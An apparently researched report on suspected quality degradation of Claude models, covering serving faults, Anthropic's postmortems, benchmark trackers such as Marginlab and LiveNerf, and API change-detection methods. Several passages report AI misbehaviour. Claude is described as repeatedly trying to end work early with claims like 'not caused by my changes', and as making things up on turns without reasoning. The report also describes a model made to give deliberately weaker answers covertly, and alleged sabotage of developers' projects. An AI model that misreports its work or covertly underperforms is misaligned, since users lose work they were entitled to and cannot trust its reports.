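The suspicion that Anthropic weakened Claude to save computing power covers four claims. Anthropic might have served a different model under the name Opus 4.5. It might have kept the model but quantized it, which means storing its numbers at lower precision. It might have made the model think less before answering, or changed settings in Claude Code, such as how much of a conversation the program keeps. Any of these could save money and lower Marginlab's pass rate, but each would leave different evidence.

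| Claim | Where the change would be | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | Anthropic's servers | Answers to fixed short prompts change while Claude Code's version stays the same, and the new answers match those of a known model such as Sonnet 4.5 |
| Lower precision | Anthropic's servers | Answers to fixed short prompts change but match no other known model; only Anthropic's records could confirm the cause |
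| Less reasoning | Servers or Claude Code | Claude uses fewer thinking tokens on the same tasks at the same setting |
| Changed harness settings | Claude Code | Two versions of Claude Code score differently on the same day, or send the model different requests |

Outsiders can check the harness most easily, because Claude Code runs on the user's computer. The amount of thinking is harder to check, but token counts are a good indication. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, after Marginlab's report. The model and its precision are hardest to check, because nobody outside Anthropic has a copy of Opus 4.5 to compare with the one on its servers.

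### The faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic had faced similar complaints the previous summer. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, which it published on 17 September 2025, traced them to three overlapping faults in its servers.

The earliest error began on 5 August, when Anthropic started sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers it had set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens at once. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's Bedrock the share never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's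 Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix by 18 September.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

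The remaining fault was in how the servers chose each token. A server ranks the possible next tokens by probability and picks one from the top of the list. An exact ranking takes longer because the model is spread over tens of chips, so Anthropic used an approximate one. In December 2024, it had added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most likely token. Engineers removed the workaround on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the cause. They did not know that the workaround was also hiding a deeper bug, which made the approximate ranking completely wrong when a server processed certain numbers of requests together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It switched to an exact ranking, which was slightly less efficient.

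For weeks, Anthropic's own tests missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its live systems.

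The post also says that Anthropic never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", and that the faults alone caused the reported problems.

The users who complained that summer had noticed a real decline, so similar complaints in January deserved attention. But the episode also shows that a company can make its model worse by accident while trying to save computing power. The approximate ranking was meant to make Claude faster to run, and the TPU misconfiguration also involved a performance optimization. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), a copy of an Anthropic incident notice, attributes the decline in Opus 4.1 to a rollout of the company's serving software and mentions that Anthropic often makes changes to improve efficiency.

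Anthropic's statement rules out deliberate cuts at busy times, but not a permanent efficiency measure that Anthropic wrongly believed was harmless.

### How server load changes answers without anyone intending it

Claude's answers can vary with the number of people using it even if Anthropic changes nothing. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

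A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums, and so the order of the additions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a main source of unintended variation, along with differences between the machines that handle successive requests. A different order of additions changes any one number only slightly, but that can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and a coding agent's run can diverge from there.

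This makes scores less predictable, but not necessarily worse. Rounding doesn't systematically favour bad code, so it should turn about as many failures into passes as passes into failures. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks, the probabilities of its possible replies fluctuated around stable averages.

A bug can turn this harmless variation into a real decline. Anthropic's approximate ranking failed only at certain batch sizes, and batch sizes depend on traffic. A bug like this could make Claude worse every afternoon, as some European users described, without anyone deciding to give them a weaker model.

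### Whether a switch at busy hours fits the chart

Antirez expected a switch to a weaker model to produce sharp steps, but saw only small ups and downs. Whether such steps appeared would depend on how weak the model was and when Marginlab ran its test. If the substitute passed 43% of Marginlab's tasks, 15 points below the baseline, it would have had to handle about 27% of the trials, or three to four of the thirteen full runs, to lower the thirty-day average by 4.1 points. Each of those runs would have had about a 60% chance of setting off Marginlab's one-day alarm, so at least one alarm would have been very likely.

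The hour of the test matters just as much. Anthropic's peak hours, 13:00 to 19:00 GMT, cover a quarter of the day. If Marginlab started its test at a random time each day, the 15-point difference would lower the average by nearly 4 points, which is close to what Marginlab reported. But people usually schedule a daily test for a fixed hour. Marginlab would never have reached the weaker model if that hour was outside the peak, and if it was within the peak, the test would have used the weaker model almost every working day and the score would have fallen by much more than 4 points.

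However, a tracker that runs at a fixed hour can detect model switching only if the switching began after the baseline was set. If Anthropic had already been switching models at that busy hour when Marginlab measured its baseline, the baseline would have been low too, and the chart would have shown no drop.

Comparing a busy hour with a quiet one would be a better test. About 170 trials at each time would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference, even if Marginlab drew fresh tasks for each run. The trials would cost roughly $700 to $1,000 at API prices. A difference would still not identify the cause, since slow responses and batch-size bugs also depend on traffic.

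### Quantization and other lasting changes

Quantization saves memory by rounding every number in a model. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and half that at 8 bits. The provider can use the freed memory to serve more people on the same chips. Unlike the rounding that varies with traffic, quantization changes the model itself, so it affects every request in the same way and can lower average quality.

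Many providers of open-weight models disclose that they quantize them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek V3.2 at 4 bits from one company and at 8 bits from two others. Anyone who doubts such a label can download the model and compare its answers with the provider's, but users can't check Claude this way because its weights are not public.

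Using low precision from the start would not make a model decline. Lower precision could explain customers' reports that Opus 4.5 got worse only if Anthropic reduced it after launch, which would produce a single lasting drop in quality. Marginlab's totals are compatible with such a drop around 8 January, because the pass rate was almost as low before the final week as during it. They are equally compatible with a baseline that was four points too high, which would also make every later week look about four points worse. A daily chart could distinguish between these explanations only if it included enough trials from before the possible drop.

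### Methods that test the endpoint directly

A coding benchmark is an expensive and indirect way to check whether a provider has changed its model. Researchers have developed cheaper methods that look for any change in how the endpoint responds, regardless of whether its answers are correct.

Log Probability Tracking, the method in Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 paper, uses the probabilities that some providers return with each token. The tester sends the model a single letter, requests one token in reply, and compares the average log probabilities of the possible replies before and after a given time. The researchers tried the method on small open-weight models after deleting some of their parameters. It detected the loss of about one parameter in a thousand, whereas a benchmark of 100 algebra questions reliably detected the change only when at least about a sixteenth were gone. Hourly checks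 would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the algebra test.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, which also made up most of the sample. If the OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft Azure endpoints all served closed models, as seems likely, each closed endpoint had about 0.3 suspected changes a year and each open-weight one about 1.1. When the researchers asked some of the providers about the changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

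This method could not have monitored Opus 4.5, because Anthropic's API did not return log probabilities. Anthropic was not among the ten providers.

The 2026 paper introduces a method called B3IT that needs only the tokens themselves. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are nearly tied. A model gives each possible token a score z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens have equal scores, each has a 50% chance. If a slight change to the model then puts one of them ahead by 0.01, its chance at a temperature of 1 rises only to 50.25%, which would take an enormous number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, the gap is effectively a thousand times larger, and the chance rises to 99.995%. If one token had been well ahead from the start, the model would have picked it every time before and after the change, and the test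 would have found nothing.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Send the endpoint many prompts of one token each, three times per prompt, at temperature zero.
2. Keep five prompts that produced more than one reply. These are the near-ties.
3. Send each of them 50 more times and record how often each reply appears.
4. At every later check, send each prompt three times and measure how far the replies have moved from the recorded shares. The distance is half the sum of the differences between the old and new shares.
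5. Average the five distances and report a change if the average rises above 0.5 and stays there.

For example, a prompt might originally produce "The" and "A" equally often. If a later check gives "The" twice and "A" once, the distance is about 0.17. If it gives "The" three times, the distance is 0.5. An unchanged model would give three identical replies a quarter of the time, so one such result is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would do this together only about once in a thousand checks. A reply that never appeared before raises the distance further. In their live trial, Chauvin and colleagues also required the average to stay below the limit for at least four days and then above it for at least four, which removes most brief fluctuations.

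They checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The provider Together AI had announced one of these changes in its changelog. On 29 January, the day of Marginlab's report, it began answering requests for one Mistral model with a different, larger one. So providers sometimes serve a different model under an old name.

B3IT could in principle work on Claude. Each check uses 15 requests of about ten input tokens and one output token, so hourly monitoring of Opus 4.5 would cost about $10 a year at API prices, compared with thousands of dollars a month for Marginlab's daily test. But Chauvin and colleagues concentrated on cheap endpoints. Their larger survey of 131 endpoints excluded any that averaged more than 50 cents per million tokens across input and output, which ruled out Opus 4.5 at $15. The endpoints they monitored in January cost an average of about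 38 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, so Opus 4.5 was very probably not one of them.

Stability Monitor, Leshin and colleagues' system for tracking the mix of answers to short requests, also works without log probabilities. When the researchers quantized a test model from 16 bits to 8, the system detected the change at the next hourly check. In live monitoring of the open-weight model Kimi K2, it reported a change at nearly every check of one provider and none at the endpoint run by the model's creator. It also flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. Leshin and colleagues report no results for Claude.

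So none of these three studies measured Opus 4.5 in January 2026. Their methods also detect harmless changes as readily as damaging ones, and cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. B3IT may react to traffic too, since rounding differences between batches are part of why near-tied prompts give different replies. A test of the API would not cover Claude Code subscriptions, which some users suspected were getting worse service.

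Reduced thinking could also go undetected. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could shorten answers at busy times without changing the first token, the only token that Log Probability Tracking and B3IT examine. Counting thinking tokens on longer tasks would be a better way to look for this.

### Motive and denials

Anthropic had a financial motive to save computing power, which was stronger a few months after Marginlab's report. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the company's servers were not keeping up with demand. AI companies have to buy capacity before they know how much they will need, and chief executive Dario Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. Later in April, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $30 billion, more than three times its level at the end of 2025. Much of the demand arrived after January, so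 the April shortage is weak evidence of how short of computing power Anthropic was when Marginlab ran its tests.

By autumn the financial worry had shifted to Anthropic's cloud commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warned that they could squeeze the company's margins if demand slowed. In that case a weaker model would save Anthropic much less money, because it would be paying for the machines whether or not it used them.

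A motive to save computing power makes the accusation plausible but is not evidence that Anthropic lowered quality. Every AI company wants to spend less on computing, even in months when its models don't get worse. Anthropic also had other ways to deal with a shortage, and it publicly used one in March by tightening its usage limits. That is slight evidence against secretly lowering quality, though a company could do both.

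Anthropic has denied weakening its models several times. In August 2024, it said it had made no changes to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or to the system that served it (quoted in Willison 2024). In April 2026, it wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, "We never intentionally degrade our models", and said that spring's faults had not affected its API or the servers running the models. These statements come from the company under suspicion, and no outsider has confirmed them. They still deserve some weight, because Anthropic published detailed accounts of its mistakes alongside them, and a false denial would be very damaging if an employee exposed it. But neither statement specifically addresses Opus 4.5 in January 2026.

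Anthropic gave its critics a better argument in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden restriction on helping people develop advanced AI. According to the model's system card, its published safety documentation (quoted in Willison, 2026), when Fable 5 detected such a request, Anthropic would make its answers less effective without telling the user. It would do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training, rather than by switching to another model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours and that Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

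Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping competitors who were breaking its terms of use, not to save computing power. The episode still shows that the company was willing, at least briefly, to give some customers deliberately weaker answers without telling them at the time, and that a provider can do this while truthfully saying that it has not substituted another model. However, the public learned of the restriction from Anthropic's own documentation. Marginlab's test could not have revealed it. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so even if coding tasks had triggered it as often as other requests, it would have affected about one trial in 3,300.

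In November, several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their machine learning projects. One compared an image model built with Claude's help to one built with Google's Gemini, and said the Gemini one looked better after a sixth as much training. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Edwin Arbus as replying that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". Arbus also acknowledged that Anthropic had hidden the Fable 5 restriction for two days in June, and called this a mistake. The dispute concerned later models and alleged sabotage, so it provides no new evidence on whether Anthropic lowered quality in January to save computing power.

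Marginlab's result gives little reason to favor deliberate cost-cutting over the other explanations. Lasting cost-cutting could have caused a drop of about four points, but so could a series of harness changes or an inaccurate baseline, both of which are common. Even a sudden ten-point drop on a known date would not show intent, because a compiler bug and a management decision can lower a score by the same amount. Telling them apart would require Anthropic's deployment records, internal messages or testimony from people who worked on the servers, and no such evidence about January 2026 has become public.

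## Whether a daily benchmark detects the faults that users notice

Nobody outside Anthropic knows what broke in January, so outsiders can't compare the drop Marginlab reported with a known cause. A better comparison is possible for spring 2026, because on 23 April Anthropic published the causes and dates of three faults that had made Claude Code worse at different times since early March. Marginlab was still running its daily benchmark, now with Opus 4.6, and its page showed nothing unusual on a day when two of the faults were active.

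### The faults of March and April

One fault was a deliberate change. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much faster answers on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April, it restored the old default and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

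Another fault was a bug in a feature meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that at each step it can see why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic caches recent conversations, which makes the next request faster and cheaper, but drops them after a period of inactivity. On 26 March it released a change that deleted old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, since a shorter conversation would cost less to process again. Claude Code was supposed to delete the reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn, keeping only the latest block.

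For example, after a user returns from lunch, Claude might decide to keep an odd function name because another program depends on it. A few steps later, Claude can still see the name but not the reason for keeping it, and may change the name. Users reported that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and made strange choices of tool. The deletions also made later requests miss the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

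From 16 to 20 April, the instruction to write less limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it on the day it released Opus 4.7. When it later removed the instructions line by line, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The complaints were "grounded in real problems", as Willison put it, although the models had not changed. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug that deleted reasoning, partly because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displays thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

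### What the tracker showed

On 6 April, StanAngeloff shared a long complaint about Claude Code on Hacker News, in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, and added that Marginlab's tracker was "reporting Nominal". *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary from the next day, also describes the tracker as showing "Nominal" around that time. The lower effort setting and the reasoning bug were both in effect on 6 April.

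No other dated reading of the tracker from March to June has been found. Marginlab may have flagged a drop on another day, and its later record can't be used to judge how it handled the length limit.

In the April thread, rzmmm asked whether benchmarks would make a decline like this trivial to confirm. The timing was good for detecting the effort change on 4 March. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so Marginlab could have collected up to 27 daily runs at high effort before then. By 6 April, its thirty-day window contained only trials from after the change.

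### Why each fault could escape the test

With 1,400 trials in that window, the tracker would raise an alarm only if the measured score fell by at least 2.3 points. If the trials were independent and the baseline was accurate, Marginlab would have flagged a real one-point drop about 16% of the time, a two-point drop 41%, a three-point drop 70% and a four-point drop 90%. The "Nominal" status is therefore decent evidence that medium effort did not lower Claude Code's score on Marginlab's tasks by four points. It is weak evidence against a loss of one or two points, which would fit Anthropic's description of "slightly lower intelligence".

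Less thinking should also have only a small effect on the overall score in this kind of test, because it should matter most on tasks that Claude sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If ten of the fifty tasks were of this kind and Claude's pass rate on them fell by ten percentage points, the overall score would fall by only two points.

The change in default reasoning effort might not have affected Marginlab's test. Marginlab tested Codex at high effort, and it may have set Claude's effort explicitly too, which would have overridden the default.

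The deleted reasoning could not have affected the score, however many trials Marginlab ran, because each benchmark task starts in a new session and runs until the agent finishes, without sitting idle for an hour. "Nominal" was probably correct for those tasks, but it did not apply to people who left a session idle that long.

The length limit did apply to short tasks, but it lasted only about four days, or 200 trials. If it lowered the pass rate by three points, the seven-day average would have fallen by at most 1.7 points, well below the 4.8-point threshold for an alarm. The chance of a seven-day alarm would have been about 12%, compared with 4% if nothing had changed. Detecting a three-point drop reliably would take about 2,100 trials, or six weeks of daily runs.

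A further problem was that Opus 4.7 was released on the same day the limit was introduced. If Marginlab switched to it immediately, following its policy of testing the best model available, it had no results for Opus 4.7 without the limit. Any baseline from those first days would have included the fault, so removing the limit would have looked like an improvement.

| Fault | In force | Could it affect a benchmark run? | Chance of an alarm |
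|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | Yes, unless Marginlab set the effort itself | 16% for a one-point drop, 90% for four points |
| Reasoning deleted after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | No | No higher than without the fault |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April | Yes | About 12% for a three-point drop, if Marginlab already had a baseline |

*The Claude Code Nerf* offers the broader explanation that Claude often recovers from its mistakes, so the final result can be the same even if the work along the way has got worse. A pass rate does not record extra attempts or how often a user has to intervene. One user in the April thread, phillipcarter, reported few problems and attributed this to splitting work into narrow, specific tasks. Benchmark tasks are more like these than like one large change that takes an afternoon.

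Another commenter, fxtentacle, suggested that a tracker with pay-per-token access would miss cuts aimed at subscribers. But these three faults were in Claude Code itself, so the method of payment probably made no difference.

### What one team found in its own logs

On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, filed the GitHub complaint that StanAngeloff shared. Axios quoted its claim that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer, and Laurenzo's collaborator Ben Vanik had kept transcripts from 30 January to 1 April. Claude itself wrote the analysis, which covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four projects. benvanik (2026) published it in full in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

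The analysis measured how Claude worked, and did not test whether the resulting code was correct.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Reversals such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

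Vanik had also written a script that stopped Claude from ending its work with phrases such as "good stopping point" or "not caused by my changes". The script caught 173 such attempts in the 17 days after 8 March and none before. The zero is hard to interpret, because Vanik wrote the script in response to these incidents and may not have been running it earlier. The total of 173 also doesn't match the published breakdowns, which add up to 176 by day and 149 across the five categories.

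The analysis estimated how much Claude was thinking from the length of a signature that Anthropic attaches to each block of thinking. In 7,146 blocks with visible text, the length of the signature had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the text, so the analysis could still make estimates after Claude Code stopped saving the text in March. The median block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 later that month and 560 in the first days of March.

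Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posting as bcherny, thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but rejected its claim that hiding the thinking had made Claude worse. Cherny said the setting that hid it changed only what users saw, and pointed to two other changes. One was the new default effort, which Cherny dated to 3 March. The other was adaptive thinking, which since 9 February had let Opus 4.6 vary how long it thought. VentureBeat reported the same response.

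The analysis's own figures support Cherny on the first point. The estimated length of thinking had already fallen before Anthropic began hiding the text. Once all the text was hidden, the estimate was about 600 characters, slightly more than the 560 in early March.

vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Cherny later admitted adaptive thinking was "under-allocating reasoning on certain turns", including some with no reasoning at all in which Claude had made things up. When asked whether any internal change could have caused the decline, Cherny said Anthropic knew of none. The bug that deleted reasoning was active at the time, and Anthropic had not yet found its cause.

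The postmortem of 23 April confirmed that Claude Code had got worse, and that two of the causes involved less thinking or lost thinking. It does not prove that Laurenzo and Vanik were right, because the confirmed faults explain little of the changes in the logs. The number of files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three faults began. The reasoning bug overlaps with only the last week of the data, and the length limit came later still.

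The new default effort is a poor explanation too, because Vanik, posting as noxa, said the problem persisted at maximum effort with adaptive thinking off. But another user said that Claude Code's effort setting did not apply to subagents, the agents that Claude starts to do part of a job. Subagents made 26% of the team's requests in March, so lower effort could still have affected some of the team's work.

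Adaptive thinking is the possible cause that best fits the dates. Anthropic introduced it four days after releasing Opus 4.6, so if it caused the decline, almost any baseline for that model would already have included the decline, and even a far more sensitive tracker might have stayed at "Nominal".

The work had changed as well. The first two weeks contain about 1,200 edits, and each of the later periods has more than 14,000. The team ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The good period also began before Opus 4.6 came out, so part of it presumably used Opus 4.5. A team that starts many agents on unfamiliar projects might see fewer reads per edit and more interruptions even if Claude had not changed. Without a fixed set of tasks, nobody can tell from the logs whether such differences came from the agent or from its work.

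In the logs after 8 March, estimated thinking was 18% shorter between 6 p.m. and 5 a.m. Pacific time than between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., which does not support the popular suspicion that Claude thinks less during American working hours. In its analysis, Claude interpreted the greater variation between hours as a sign that Anthropic was rationing thinking according to load, but some hours had few samples and the mix of projects could also have varied.

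In another user's logs, reported in timetobuildbob's *I Was Running Broken AI for 5 Days*, the average grade of automated Claude Code sessions fell from 0.712 before 16 April to 0.655 while the length limit was in force. The sessions became less than half as long and produced about half as many deliverables. But the average grade fell further, to 0.640, after Anthropic removed the limit. The number of sessions had also risen from about 10 a day to 34, and some may have moved to Opus 4.7 when it came out.

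A language model that judged the transcripts scored them higher during those days, perhaps because of a bias toward shorter text, though the user may also have changed the judge around then. Marginlab's hidden tests avoid that weakness because they grade only the code.

### LiveNerf's results for Opus 5.5

In September 2026, a developer who posts as NinjaHawk started LiveNerf, an open-source tracker that differs from Marginlab's in almost every respect. It asks Claude questions in science, general knowledge and mathematics, keeping the Claude Code version, prompts and settings fixed. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports the results.

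On 24 September, about two and a half days after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, NinjaHawk began by asking the model 2,336 questions four times each. Opus 5.5 answered about 93% correctly on the first attempt. About 97% of the questions were no use for detecting small changes, because the model got them either always right or always wrong. NinjaHawk chose 78 questions that the model sometimes answered correctly, and has asked the same ones every day since, along with 12 control questions.

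| Period | Accuracy | Change from baseline, with standard error | Median output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 10 | 58.4% | Baseline | 588 |
| Days 11 to 20 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 points | 606 |
| Days 21 to 30 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 points | 594 |

Neither change was significant. NinjaHawk estimates that LiveNerf can reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more over ten days, so the results rule out a large lasting decline on these questions but not a small one.

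LiveNerf also has a positive control, a deliberate change made to check that a test can detect it. NinjaHawk lowered the reasoning effort and, separately, replaced Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5. Marginlab never described a positive control.

| Deliberate change | Change in accuracy | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High to medium effort | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| High to low effort | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
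| Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | −23% |

If the margins are standard errors, as they are in the daily results, none of these drops in accuracy is significant at the 5% level. NinjaHawk used a stricter threshold of 99% confidence and concluded that LiveNerf's accuracy scores could not reliably distinguish Opus 5 from Opus 5.5. The daily windows contain more answers than these trials did, but judging by its margins, LiveNerf would probably still flag a real 4.2-point drop in only about one window in three.

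The token counts are much better evidence. A 26% cut would take the median from 588 tokens to about 435, but the median never moved by more than about 3%. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have switched Opus 5.5 to something like medium effort for a whole ten-day window.

The effect of lower effort on accuracy may look large because NinjaHawk chose the most sensitive questions. If lower effort had affected only those 78, a 4.2-point drop among them would have been a 0.14-point drop across all 2,336. Choosing borderline questions makes a tracker far more sensitive, but it also picks up bad ones, because a model may answer inconsistently when a question is unclear. NinjaHawk reviewed 80 questions, including two later excluded, and found that eight had answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 were ambiguous. It kept the 78 to avoid changing the test halfway through, and published a separate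 analysis of how much the faulty questions mattered.

### Choosing what to measure

LiveNerf would almost certainly have missed all three spring faults, because its old version of Claude Code, with a fixed effort setting, would not have received the new default, the reasoning bug or the length limit. Its steady score is evidence about the model and Anthropic's servers, but very weak evidence about the product customers were using.

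| | Marginlab | LiveNerf | Laurenzo and Vanik's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of Claude Code | Latest | Fixed | Whatever the team was using |
| Work | 50 coding tasks a day | The same 78 questions every day | Real projects, which changed |
| Sessions | One task from start to finish | One question | Often 30 minutes or more, with many agents |
| Main measure | Pass rate | Accuracy and output tokens | Reads per edit, thinking and interruptions |
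| Threshold | Checked daily over three windows | Set in advance for ten-day windows | None |

Marginlab's page also showed token counts, but its alarm depended on the pass rate. If medium effort cut tokens on coding tasks by about a quarter, a chart of token counts for the same tasks should have shown a clear drop in early March. StanAngeloff quoted only the status label, so it is unclear whether the chart showed one.

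Token counts can also show a fault that an average pass rate hides. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) describes a developer who examined 390,195 Codex records and reported a problem in which the model's reasoning stopped at exactly 516 tokens and the answer was wrong. A pass rate would count these cases with ordinary failures, but a chart of token counts would show them as a spike at 516.

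But an alarm based on token counts would only be a reason to investigate, because the length limit was bound to reduce output whether or not it harmed the code. The alarm might also not have gone off. Opus 4.7, which arrived with the limit, writes more than Opus 4.6, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

To detect faults like the deleted reasoning, a tracker has to include interrupted sessions. A tester could stop Claude partway through some tasks, wait just over an hour, ask it to continue, and compare the results with the same tasks run without a pause. The sessions could wait in parallel, so the pauses would add only about an hour in total. Even this test might have missed the bug in March, because the bug did not appear in most command-line sessions. Recording the requests that Claude Code sends would have been a simpler check. After the idle hour, every request contained an instruction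 to discard all but the latest reasoning, and a tester could have found it by comparing requests from two versions, without grading any tasks.

Thresholds are more convincing when the tester sets them before seeing the data. NinjaHawk decided in advance what would count as a change, which leaves little room to pick a favourable date or window. Laurenzo and Vanik chose 8 March as their main dividing line after the fact, though reads per edit had fallen most in February. The user behind timetobuildbob wrote an alarm after Anthropic's postmortem and found that it would have gone off within two or three days of the length limit being introduced. On its first live run, after Anthropic had removed the limit, the alarm went off for both Opus and Sonnet, so the alarm in April may have had another cause.

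### Running a fixed and a current version side by side

In January, a commenter with the username "stared" asked Marginlab to also run the benchmark with a harness that never changed. If both harnesses ran the same tasks at the same time with the same model, comparing their scores would narrow down the cause of a drop.

| Fixed version | Latest version | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falls | A change in Claude Code |
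| Falls | Falls by the same amount | A change in the model, the servers or the test machine |
| Falls | Steady | A decline elsewhere that an update to Claude Code has offset, or an old version that no longer works well |
| Steady | Steady | No change that these tasks can detect |

If a fixed version of Claude Code had kept its score in spring 2026 while the latest version's score fell, that would have independently supported Anthropic's statement that its servers were unaffected. A drop in both scores would have contradicted the statement.

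The comparison needs no baseline from weeks earlier. But if Claude Code varied as much as the median agent that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, detecting a three-point difference would still take about 2,000 trials of each version, or forty days at 50 a day.

However, a tester could run those trials in a single batch after a complaint instead of over forty days, as long as Anthropic still serves the model and accepts the old version of Claude Code. The length limit was in force for only four days, but the release that contained it could have been tested for much longer. The 4,000 trials would cost about $8,000 to $12,000 at the January estimate of $2 to $3 each, so it would make sense to run them only when token counts or complaints suggest a problem.

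A tester who uses a fixed version of Claude Code would still have to set the effort level explicitly and check that the requests stay the same, because Anthropic can change some settings remotely. Anthropic also adjusts Claude Code for each new model, so an old version may handle a new model badly for reasons that no customer would encounter. The tester would therefore have to choose a new fixed version whenever the model changes, and test both the old and new models for a while to keep the record continuous.
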